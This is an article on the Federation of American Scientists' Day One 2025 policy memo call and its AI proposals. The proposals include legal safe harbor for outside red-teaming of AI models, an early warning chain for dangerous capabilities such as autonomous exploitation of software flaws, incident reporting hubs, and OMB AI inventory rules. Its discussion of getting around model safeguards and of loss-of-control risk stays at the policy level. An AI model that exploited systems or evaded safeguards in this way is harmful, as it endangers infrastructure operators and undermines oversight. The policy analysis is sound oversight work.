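# Day One 2025: the Federation of American Scientists' call for policy memos for the administration that took office in 2025

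## How the call worked and who it was written for

Day One 2025 was a call for science and technology policy proposals that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) opened in March 2024, about eight months before the US presidential election. FAS asked researchers, practitioners and other people outside government for short memos that state a problem, explain the opportunity to act on it and set out steps for a named part of the federal government. The memos were intended for the next administration, whoever won the election. FAS published them up to March 2025 and gathered them into portfolios by subject, one of which covers artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies. Despite the similar name, the project is separate from Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's plan for the same presidential transition.

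FAS is a nonprofit, nonpartisan policy organisation in Washington, DC. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded it in 1945. FAS's *Bold Energy and Environment Policy for 2025 and Beyond* traces the organisation's present method to the scientists who left their laboratories to argue in Washington for civilian control of the atom. FAS calls that method policy entrepreneurship, a name it adopted only recently, according to its *2025 annual report* (2025). A policy entrepreneur, in this usage, develops a policy idea and then works to get it adopted.

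### The first round

The Day One Project, the programme behind the call, began in 2019 with the aim of giving 100 ready-made proposals to the administration that would take office in January 2021. In *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas*, FAS's chief executive, Daniel Correa (2024), cites two of its memos as successes. Mike Stebbins and Geoff Ling proposed ARPA-H, a federal agency for high-risk health research modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The government has since created it, and Congress had given it more than $2.5 billion by early 2024. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed Focused Research Organizations, which are independent teams, run rather like startups, that each work on one scientific or technical problem. They were meant for work that needs more coordinated engineering than a university can provide and that companies cannot quickly make profitable.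 Philanthropists have funded a network of them, and Correa says the memo also inspired several federal initiatives.

Between the first round and the 2024 call, FAS ran 18 "accelerators", courses in which would-be authors developed their ideas together. By Correa's count, they had 183 participants and produced another 132 memos and recommendations. One of the memos, by Lauren Shum, was about lead pollution from aviation fuel. Correa says it helped lay the groundwork for the Environmental Protection Agency's formal finding in October 2023 that such pollution is a danger.

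FAS also advertises totals for the whole programme: over $2.6 billion in federal investment "inspired", eight new federal initiatives and four executive actions. FAS's *Changing Policy from a Noun to a Verb* already gave these totals in April 2024, before contributors to the new round had submitted anything, so they are not evidence about Day One 2025. The $2.6 billion probably includes ARPA-H's budget, which would account for nearly all of it. The figures also do not show how much any memo contributed to a decision that many people were pressing for.

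### From four subjects to five

Correa announced Day One 2025 on 21 March 2024 with four priority areas: government capacity, emerging technologies and global risk, innovation and competitiveness, and energy and environment. AI shared an area with nuclear conflict, biological risks and threats to the planet, and did not yet have its own. Correa's example of a good memo in that area, however, was a fairly domestic proposal for an AI centre of excellence to reduce disparities in maternal health.

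The first deadline was 28 June 2024. Feliú-Mójer, in *Submit science policy ideas to The Day One Project*, passed the call on to readers of Ciencia Puerto Rico, a network for Puerto Rican science, and said FAS wanted memos of 600 to 800 words. The four areas had become five by the time FAS put up the initiative's landing page, *Day One 2025* (2024), dated 20 August. On 29 October, a week before the election, FAS staff members Ngun and Young (2024) named the five in *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity*: AI and emerging technologies; global security; government capacity; energy and the environment; and R&D, innovation and competitiveness. So FAS had split the old combined area in two, with nuclear weapons in one and AI in the other. It may have done so partly because a separate FAS sprint on AI legislation had produced a batch of memos in June.

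Ngun and Young also reported that FAS had worked with more than 100 policy entrepreneurs across the country, and said the memos would come out over the following weeks. Publication continued into March 2025. FAS's *Publication Archive* has twelve memos from the week of 3 to 9 December, and the landing page lists thirty more, dated from 17 December 2024 to 13 March 2025. Of those thirty, 22 appeared before the inauguration on 20 January, the "Day One" of the project's name. The other eight, including several of the AI memos, appeared after it.

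The AI area became the FAS portfolio *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*. Its 27 memos fall under four headings: AI safety; privacy and equity; the government's capacity to use AI; and innovation and competitiveness.

### From idea to memo

FAS's *Day One 2025 Idea Open Call Government Capacity* set out the problems the organisation saw in hiring, procurement and oversight, and listed "priority questions" under each. For instance, FAS asked how agencies might recruit on the basis of tested skills and how they might build a promotion system based on merit. A narrower question was how to shift agencies' work under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act from compliance towards actual security. Contributors who answered these questions could propose their own solutions, but to problems that FAS had already defined.

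The fullest description of the steps that followed comes from the project's year-round open call as it stood in mid-2025, in FAS's *Democratizing the policymaking process*. An applicant described the idea in 350 words or fewer and added a few sentences on the challenge, the opportunity and the plan of action. FAS wanted to know five things:

- what the idea was, with the research or data behind it
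- which pressing problem it would solve
- why the moment was right
- who the "customer" was, and what steps that customer should take
- what would become possible if it worked

The question about the customer shaped the memos most. To answer it, an author has to find the office with the power to act, which is why so many Day One memos are addressed to one agency or to Congress and propose a particular programme, rule or appropriation.

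FAS staff reviewed applications every month and accepted ideas on a rolling basis, with no cap on the number. Applicants with the most compelling ideas then worked with FAS's experts through written exchanges, which FAS expected to take about 10 to 15 hours over a couple of months. FAS also promised to connect them with "idea customers", people in a position to help carry out the proposal. Several people could write a memo together, with one person submitting it for the group.

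Largely the same terms applied to Day One 2025 in its last months. A copy of the page from January 2025 lists the same 350-word submission, hours of revision and limit on the finished memo, though FAS then described the review as "bi-weekly". The notice of the June 2024 deadline specified 600 to 800 words, which suggests that the earliest contributors sent in something closer to a draft.

FAS meant work on the memos to continue after publication. For AI safety, it went beyond introductions and offered some authors a structured period of advocacy from 13 January to 30 June 2025. Fellows in its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* committed an average of five hours a week, attended group check-ins twice a month and took part in training by the Aspen Tech Policy Hub. FAS gave preference to people who had written a Day One proposal or taken part in one of the project's accelerators,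 and to those early in their careers or new to policy work.

The stated limit on a finished memo was two to three pages and under 1,000 words, but hardly any memos kept to it. FAS puts an estimated reading time on everything it publishes. Correa's launch post, at about 980 words, is labeled "4 min read", while the thirty memos from December to March are labeled 5 to 29 minutes, with a median of 9. At the pace of Correa's post, the median memo would be about 2,200 words, the shortest about 1,200, and the longest, William Bonvillian's on restoring American manufacturing, around 7,000. Reading times are a rough measure, and FAS may include notes and appendices in them, but the gap is too wide for rounding to explain. A few memos came close to the limit, including one from early December on the size of the US force of land-based nuclear missiles, which has a four-minute label. The project's current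 page, FAS's *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, calls a memo "concise" and gives no word limit.

A nine-minute memo is closer to a briefing paper than to a two-page note, which matters to a busy official. The extra length also gave authors room for details about budgets, legal authorities and sequence that would not have fit in a strict 1,000 words.

### Writing before the result

Correa wrote that FAS saw opportunities for progress whichever party won, and that it looked for ideas with support on both sides. The call had to be bipartisan because neither FAS nor the memo writers knew who would read the memos. Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic candidate at the first deadline, in June 2024, and Kamala Harris had replaced him by the time Ngun and Young wrote.

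Ngun and Young advised contributors to have a complete proposal ready before any transition team asked for one, "perhaps with contingencies to reposition its appeal". Contributors could present the same idea in terms of jobs, economic efficiency or social equity, depending on the audience, and test each version on people with different backgrounds. For a proposal with no prospects on its own, Ngun and Young suggested folding it into a bill or report that the government has to produce every year, or attaching it to an issue that was certain to see movement in 2025, such as AI. They also said that major legislation has its best chance in the first 100 days of a presidency.

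This is sensible advice, and FAS gave it before the election result, so the later changes of wording were not simply improvised after Donald Trump's victory. But it assumes that the substance of an idea can stay the same while its justification changes. That works well for a proposal to speed up federal hiring, but less well where the parties disagree about the goal, as they did on some of the call's subjects. FAS asked for ideas on decarbonising buildings, and Correa promised a "prosperous, equitable and safe" future in the launch post. On FAS's *Election 2024* (2024) page, the organisation's associate director of clean energy praised the Biden administration's energy laws as the strongest in the world's history and described the alternative as retreat. A reader on the incoming Republican team could reasonably have doubted that the energy portfolio was written with them in mind.

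AI policy was easier to pitch to either candidate. On the same page Clara Langevin, FAS's AI policy specialist, who wrote one of the AI memos, addressed the next administration "be it Trump or Harris". She asked it to coordinate agencies, Congress and both parties on risks including biased systems that shut people out of housing and health care, deepfakes, and the unknown dangers of more advanced models. These issues did not all appeal equally to both candidates, but neither party had a settled position on most of them, so an author in late 2024 could reasonably hope that either would listen.

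In the AI portfolio, FAS notes that each memo stands alone, belongs to its authors and does not necessarily reflect the views of the other contributors, and that the list as a whole is not a consensus. FAS therefore did not have to reconcile the memos with one another, and Day One 2025 was not a platform like that of a party or campaign.

### How many ideas there were

In mid-2025 FAS invited prospective authors to look through the "200+ ideas of Day One 2025". FAS's own documents suggest that many of those ideas predated the 2024 call.

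FAS gave the same figure, more than 200 ideas, for the programme's whole library and for Day One 2025, and it is not clear that it ever counted the new memos separately. On the day the new call opened, Correa gave figures of a hundred ideas from the first round and 132 from the accelerators, which make 232. While FAS was still inviting proposals on government capacity, it was already directing contributors to "over 200 policy ideas written by experts". Around January 2025 it gave the project's totals as more than 200 ideas and more than 300 contributors, whereas Ngun and Young had counted a hundred or so people for this round.

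The portfolios mix old and new memos. FAS says that experts "developed, refined, or resurfaced" the energy proposals. One of these is for community navigators, local guides who help towns get federal climate money, and Correa had cited it in the launch post as a memo already in the library. *Bold Innovation Policy for 2025 and Beyond* includes the Focused Research Organizations memo, which FAS elsewhere dates to 2020, and its summary still contains a call for "the next administration" to create these organizations. FAS warns in a closing note that memos marked as previously published "may contain outdated political references". One summary uses the phrase "building back better", Biden's 2020 slogan, about recovery from the pandemic. There is also some double counting, since a proposed clearinghouse to help teachers with AI and data science appears in both the innovation and the AI portfolios.

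Other memos came from FAS sprints that ran alongside the call. When FAS listed thirty memos on the Day One 2025 landing page in late October 2024, 25 of them dated from April to June, before the page existed. Fifteen came from the sprint on AI legislation, which had closed to submissions on 29 March, eight days after Correa's launch post. Most of the others dealt with extreme heat. Thirteen of the fifteen AI memos reappear in the finished AI portfolio, which contains 27. They were written mainly for Congress in the spring of 2024, when Biden was president and new AI legislation looked possible.

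## What the AI and emerging-technology memos proposed

Nearly all of the portfolio's 27 memos concern AI, although its title also covers other emerging technologies. FAS sorts the memos into four groups, each of which includes some from the 2024 sprint on AI legislation.

| Group | Memos | From the sprint | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6 | 2 | synthetic content, children, teachers, advanced models |
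| Privacy and tech equity | 6 | 3 | health and student data, bias |
| Government capacity | 6 | 3 | purchasing, grants, schools, standards |
| Innovation and competitiveness | 9 | 5 | teacher training, research, antitrust, visas |
| Total | 27 | 13 | |

Education is the commonest subject. Ten of the 27 memos are about schools, pupils or teachers, and they turn up in all four groups.

FAS used "AI safety" more loosely than researchers in that field, who usually mean preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Of the six memos under the heading, two are about synthetic content, one is about protecting children, and one proposes a resource centre for teachers. The other two deal with independent testing of AI models and with threats from their most dangerous abilities. Both came from the sprint, so the open call added no memos on the dangers of advanced AI. FAS's introduction to the group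 mentions neither, though it describes a disaster-management centre that is not among the 27 memos.

For the sprint, FAS's *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* asked for pragmatic, bipartisan proposals that Congress could enact, rather than memos for federal agencies. FAS reasoned that the White House and the agencies had been active on AI while Congress had passed none of the many frameworks before it. It paid $1,500 for each accepted proposal and allowed up to 3,000 words. The work began in mid-April 2024, and FAS published the results between 24 and 28 June. FAS's *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) lists fifteen memos: six on education, four on research and innovation, three on trust and safety, and two on health care. FAS left two of them out of the later portfolio, a plan for reporting AI incidents and a plan for shared classified offices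 for defence contractors.

In the rest of the portfolio, Rachel Cummings and seven co-authors want agencies to share data through privacy-enhancing technologies, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Shivam Saran wants merging companies to disclose their AI tools and antitrust agencies to have more data scientists to catch software that fixes prices or suppresses wages. Leigh McCormack proposes standards and audits for AI that advises clinicians, because biased tools could widen gaps in care. FAS also published two memos for Day One 2025 that do not appear on the AI portfolio page. One would create an AI Corps to place specialists in each of the health department's ten agencies, and the other would have the government fund large, shared life science datasets suitable for AI. Separate memos cover self-driving labs,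 AI purchasing, AI in grant competitions and teacher recruitment.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

Testing whether an AI model is safe requires trying to make it misbehave, which companies' terms of service often forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that independent researchers therefore risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. A year later, according to the memo, some paid for reports of security flaws, but few did much to encourage or protect safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a guarantee that companies will not punish people who follow agreed rules for good-faith research.

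The academic paper behind the memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked companies to offer this guarantee voluntarily. The FAS memo asked Congress to act instead, and reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them. Congress had already ordered the Defense Department to set up a "bug bounty", which pays people for finding security flaws in the AI models the department is adopting. The memo recommended that Congress extend the payments to reports of unsafe behaviour, and add a safe harbor for research on generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that offered one to people studying social media.

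Klyman and colleagues gave no cost estimate and drafted legal text only for the bounty, which would cover the models the Pentagon uses and would not stop a company from banning a researcher. The safe harbor is more important, but they left most of it open, including what counts as good faith and whether companies could still suspend accounts. They acknowledged that a copyright exemption would not be enough, since researchers could still be liable under the main federal anti-hacking law. They were less careful in claiming that safety testing adds no risk, on the grounds that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. A published method for getting around a model's safeguards can still help someone who would not have found it alone, so any workable safe harbor needs rules about disclosure.

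Congress does not appear to have created one by late 2026. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief by the same authors for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, again makes much the same case. Access still depends largely on the companies. OpenAI, for instance, selects its own network of outside testers and decides what to commission from them, CyberScoop has reported.

### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

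In 2024, AI companies were already testing their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, but nobody had settled what should happen when a test found one. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024), by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a chain of reporting for such cases. The memo condensed a longer report, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues. Here, a "dual-use" capability is one that could do serious harm but might also help defenders.

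In one memo's example, a company developing a model discovers that the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. The company tells a government coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA checks the finding, then arranges for operators of critical infrastructure to use the model on their own systems so that they can patch vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

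The coordinator would be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. Congress would require reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to send the results of their dangerous-capability tests, their safety measures and details of the computing they used. They would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which rivals might want to steal. BIS would send each report to one of six working groups, which would cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of control over AI. Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the BIS office would cost $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

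BIS was a natural choice mainly because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI already required companies to report to it. The memo proposed putting that requirement into law, partly because the next administration might overturn it. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that train large models or acquire big computing clusters (Winston & Strawn, *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, 2024). Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office.

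The computing threshold is the plan's weakest point, because more efficient training can produce an equally dangerous model with too few operations to trigger the reporting requirement. To address this, the memo proposed letting the government lower the threshold, for example to 10²⁵ operations. The government could also raise it if models at the original level proved not to be dangerous enough to warrant reporting.

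Their example of a model that finds and exploits software flaws came close to happening. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could outdo all but the most skilled people at such work. It then restricted the release, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recounts. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The order gave them until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

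Under the order, officials test models against classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones qualify as "covered frontier models". The government asks developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, receive them. As in the 2024 memo, the government learns of dangerous capabilities early and defenders can use the model first. But the order's tests cover only one of the memo's six areas of risk, and participation is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or clearance for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). An October 2026 FAS memo criticises the NSA's role in both helping to set the benchmarks and deciding which models meet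 them.

### Reporting incidents

Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to detect dangerous abilities before they caused an incident. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a system for learning from incidents and near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative already kept databases of AI incidents, but they relied mostly on news coverage and so missed incidents that companies didn't disclose. The four authors, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wanted Congress to create a national AI Incident Reporting Hub, where companies, researchers and members of the public could voluntarily report harm that an AI system had caused or seemed likely to cause.

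NIST, the federal standards agency, would probably run the hub. The authors thought companies would be more willing to report to NIST because it has long worked with them but does not regulate them. They borrowed the arrangement from American aviation, where people report safety problems in confidence to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator. Contributors could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff, and only government agencies would see sensitive technical details. Contributors who let others see a redacted version of their report would get better access to the hub's data. Employees who reported their own companies would have legal protection from retaliation.

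The estimated cost was $10 million to $25 million a year. The lower figure came from the initial funding of the US AI Safety Institute, NIST's unit for testing advanced models. The upper figure was scaled down from the $73.9 million that a mandatory federal programme for reporting cyberattacks had in 2024, but the memo did not show how.

Under a voluntary system, a company with an embarrassing failure has little reason to report it. Croxton and colleagues replied that reporting earns public trust and goodwill from enforcement agencies, and that whistleblowers would supply some of what companies withheld. The aviation comparison is weaker than it looks, because the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations when the person responsible reports them, and NIST has no penalties to waive. A later study of reporting systems in nine safety-critical settings, *Designing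 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), considers mandatory reporting above set thresholds as well as voluntary channels.

ARI's *Policy Recommendations* proposed the idea to the new Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a narrower version, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The bipartisan bill would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database. The committee had approved a predecessor in 2024, with "Incident" in its title instead of "Flaw", according to *Passed Out of House Science Committee* (2024), from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross.

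Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the database would record flaws, meaning conditions that could let a system breach a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. For actual incidents, NIST would only bring people together to consider a tracking process and judge whether it was worth the cost. The bill includes no funding, guarantee of confidentiality, protection for whistleblowers or safe harbor for researchers. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD* describes a separate programme that lawmakers have proposed for the military.

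### A foundation to support NIST

Many of the memos would give NIST more work, and Aleksandra Srdanovic's *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* (2024) addressed how the agency could afford it. She noted that NIST had a budget of $1 billion to $1.3 billion for all its work, had received less than it requested since fiscal 2022, and could not match private-sector pay. She proposed that Congress authorise an independent charity to raise private money for NIST's programmes. Several agencies already have one, and the foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has raised $2.2 billion since 1995.

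Srdanovic took her examples of what a NIST foundation might do from a paper that the Institute for Progress, another think tank, published the same month. The foundation could pay for fellowships to attract people who might otherwise work for AI companies, test new models at short notice and run large prize competitions. The Institute for Progress insisted that private money should not replace public funding. Srdanovic did not estimate what the foundation would cost or raise, but she cited a $200 million pledge that ten philanthropies made in 2023 for work on AI in the public interest.

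Private money also brings the risk that donors will influence the work. Srdanovic acknowledged this, citing allegations that the National Football League tried to influence the choice of researchers for a brain-injury study it was funding, and Coca-Cola's donations to the CDC's foundation for research on obesity and diet. She proposed requiring donors to declare their interests, banning anonymous gifts, and keeping donors out of decisions about projects. She did not propose refusing money from the companies whose models NIST tests. Donors can also shape an agency's priorities by choosing what to pay for, and rules about project management don't prevent that.

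A bipartisan bill would create such a body, called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology. Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte introduced it on 1 April 2025, and senators from both parties backed a companion version, according to *Rep. Haley Stevens (D-MI) Introduces Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Help NIST Lead* (2025), from Stevens's office. More than a year later, AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025*, showed no action after its introduction. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, FAS also suggested a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department as another route.

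The shortage of money continues. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The philanthropies' 2023 pledge was 20 times that sum, which shows both the appeal of a foundation and how much influence its donors could have.

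The House Science Committee has also approved a bill that would establish the centre in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. Congress would have to provide the money separately. The House's spending plan for 2027 would cut NIST as a whole by $160 million, to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026).

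### Tracing synthetic content

Two memos from early 2025 proposed that NIST help people tell whether content was made by AI. Di Cooke's, published three days before the inauguration, is mainly about building up research. Its title refers to the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when fakes are common and genuine evidence is therefore easier to dismiss. Cooke asked NIST to set up national research centres at universities, build a database of synthetic content and hold prize competitions for better countermeasures, with dedicated funding from Congress for all three. This approach needs steady funding because detection tools and databases built on one generation of fakes can be of little use against the next.

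Marilyn Zhang's February 2025 memo addressed the provenance of text, meaning the record of where it came from. That record can be a label in a file or a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, but copying strips out the label and editing weakens the pattern. "Fuzzy provenance" instead compares a passage with known AI output and looks for a near-identical match. Zhang wanted NIST's AI Safety Institute to advise on how to show readers a provenance record or a fuzzy match within one click. She suggested that NIST could also advise companies on letting search engines index what their free models have written, so that passages could be compared with it.

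This would work best on text that someone had copied with few changes from a popular free chatbot. A thorough rewrite could prevent a match, and a model running on a person's own computer may leave no public record. The index would also raise privacy problems, since people put personal details into their requests and chatbots repeat them in their answers.

The office Zhang addressed was renamed less than four months later. NIST has since also dropped "Safety" from the name of the institute's consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations. Congress has shown more interest in the area Cooke covered. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 35–0 for the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, under which NIST would support research, testing and standards for detecting synthetic content and disclosing its origin. Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed adding a pilot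 programme on standards for what users see, which was closer to Zhang's idea, but withdrew the amendment.

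## How FAS adjusted to the Trump administration

Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 meant that the Day One memos, many of which FAS had yet to publish, would go to his administration. A week before the election, FAS staff had advised contributors to be ready to present the same idea in different ways, and FAS did some of this itself in the AI portfolio. In the portfolio's introduction, FAS quotes Ronald Reagan ("The best way to predict the future is to create it") and says AI could help the government "cut waste, and boost taxpayer value". The conclusion still includes equity among the goals of AI policy, however, and one group of memos kept "Tech Equity" in its title.

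The memos are just as mixed. Leigh McCormack's has "health equity" in its title. John Whitmer and Maggie Beiting-Parrish wanted the Department of Education to lead a national service that would review classroom AI for bias against minority students. Megan Brewster argued for digital product passports, electronic records that would stay with goods through use and recycling, partly because waste does the most harm in poor areas and communities of colour. FAS left this language in place while Trump was ordering agencies to drop diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, so the executive branch was unlikely to welcome these proposals.

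Rewording could not help a proposal if the agency it was meant for was closing or changing. The AI Safety Institute closed or changed in this way after Marilyn Zhang addressed her memo to it. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reports that the administration slashed the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps and 18F, a well-known team of government technologists. After those cuts, the proposal for an AI Corps in the health department did not look promising either. Some of the evidence behind the memos also became unavailable. In February 2025, FAS added a note to at least one memo, apologising for broken links because several government websites had gone offline.

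### Waste as an argument for AI safeguards

FAS's *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, by Dan Bateyko, published on 30 January 2025, is the clearest example of a memo pitched to the new administration. Its first sentence offers the Trump administration a chance to "spot wasteful spending" and protect Americans from unchecked AI decisions.

Bateyko's memo covered competitive grants, for which an agency sets the criteria and chooses the winners. The Biden administration had made agencies adopt safeguards for their own AI but had exempted grants. A police force or housing authority could therefore use federal money to buy an AI system that a federal agency would have had to test before using. Few of the 26 grantmaking agencies had written their own AI policies. Bateyko also reviewed a large set of funding notices and found that only a handful set any standard for the quality of AI in a proposal.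 These notices matter because agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun, as Bateyko and Levy (2025) explain in the academic study behind the memo.

He gave three examples of what can go wrong. Local officials used a housing department grant meant to protect public housing residents to buy facial recognition cameras, then used the cameras to watch and evict those residents. Senators found that the Justice Department had not checked whether police forces with grants for predictive policing were obeying civil rights law. A federal contest to forecast which offenders would commit new crimes rewarded entrants for exploiting the scoring system, according to researchers, and produced trivial solutions that could not work in practice.

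Bateyko wanted agencies to act at each stage of a grant:

- **Before the award**, applicants would disclose how they planned to use AI, in more detail where the risks were higher. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for the whole executive branch, would add AI risk assessments to the Uniform Guidance, its rulebook for grants.
- **During the competition**, people who understood the technology would sit on judging panels, with OMB arranging for agencies to share experts. Agencies would also share what they knew about an applicant's past audits and violations.
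- **After the award**, agencies would monitor the AI and cut off or reclaim money from repeat offenders. Congress could make cut-offs compulsory for the worst cases, and grantees would have a way to dispute them.

He also wanted agencies to fund research on measuring AI's harms and to encourage whistleblowers.

The memo has no cost estimate. New grant terms about AI might also have little force, since the memo's own evidence shows that agencies almost never withhold money from grantees who break the substantive terms of a grant. More paperwork could also put off good applicants. Bateyko recognised this and advised agencies not to demand disclosures about routine uses.

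Very little in Bateyko's plan depends on who is president. He led with the argument about waste because it was the most likely to interest the Trump administration. He still cared about civil rights, and suggested that agencies might require applicants to show that they had looked for less discriminatory algorithms.

### The letter on AI inventories

Five weeks later, FAS used a similar approach to influence an upcoming OMB decision. Federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. In 2024 OMB had expanded these inventories through memorandum M-24-10, and agencies had begun to report more about risks and safeguards. The new administration planned to revise M-24-10 in mid-March 2025.

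On 6 March, FAS and 16 other organisations wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to lead the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The signatories included Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Citizen and the National Fair Housing Alliance. In FAS's *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), they asked the administration to keep the inventories "at their current level of detail".

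They credited the inventories to Trump, whose Executive Order 13960 had created them in December 2020, and did not mention Biden. They noted that Congress had since written the requirement into law. They argued that the lists let the public check that agencies were spending tax money wisely, helped agencies learn which systems worked, and showed companies what the government might want to buy. Civil rights came up only in a quotation from another of Trump's first-term orders. In a press release the same day, FAS (2025) was more direct about risk, pointing out that the Department of Homeland Security had reported 158 active uses, 29 of them high-risk, and had documented how it was reducing the risks of 24.

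FAS was on polite terms with Kratsios. After his confirmation hearing, it said that his words and record offered "encouragement" that scientists could work constructively with him, and added a reminder about research funding and the supply of trained scientists.

On 3 April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo still required nearly every agency to compile an inventory at least once a year and post a public version, but it left the contents to later instructions. This was a limited concession, since the law already required inventories and FAS had asked about their detail.

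The instructions came in an internal document dated 27 June, which FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* compared with the Biden version. Agencies still had to report how far along each system was, whether they had bought or built it, and whether it involved personal information. OMB also added questions about the problem a system was meant to solve and the name of any vendor. But for the riskiest uses, now called "high-impact", agencies no longer had to say:

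- whether they told people that they were dealing with AI
- whether people could opt out
- whether the system could act without human intervention
- whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups

The final version of OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) kept questions about testing, independent review, fail-safes and appeals for high-impact systems already in use. It also let agencies report twenty common uses, such as drafting documents and writing code, collectively. Agencies could not withhold an entry from the public just to avoid embarrassment.

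The combined inventory that OMB published in April 2026 had 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105 per cent rise from the 1,757 uses that OMB first published for 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* measured the rise from the corrected 2024 total of 2,133. Part of the increase came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 after it began to include research and development, but the agency told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much.

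The inventory had more entries, but not more information about each one. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less than the year before about how it protected veterans. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders complained, in Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026), that most descriptions ran to about a sentence, too little to judge a system by. Even so, the inventory showed that the health department's Administration for Children and Families was using AI to flag grants that conflicted with Trump's orders on diversity, whereas Bateyko had wanted agencies to scrutinise how grantees used AI.

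FAS got the public inventories it wanted, but several of the questions that matter most to people affected by a system were dropped. It is hard to credit the letter even for the survival of the inventories, because the law required them and Lynne Parker, who had played a major role in setting them up during Trump's first term, was back in a senior post at OSTP.

A year after the letter, Langevin openly criticized M-25-21, objecting that it had replaced duties to prevent discrimination with appeals after the fact, exempted pilot projects from the full safeguards and given each agency more freedom to design its own procedures. She doubted that agencies could manage this after 317,000 people had left the federal workforce in 2025. She also acknowledged earlier failures, citing 2023 research that found nearly half of agencies had not published a required inventory.

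### New work on safety and fairness

FAS and the Aspen Institute began their AI safety fellowship a week before the inauguration, so FAS had chosen the subject while Biden was still president. Two of the six fellows, Jam Kraprayoon and Joe O'Brien, had helped write the early warning memo. FAS published the fellows' six memos on 10 and 11 June 2025. Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt (2025) introduced them in *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future*, arguing that "the path to responsible AI innovation runs through safety" because people will not adopt technology they distrust.

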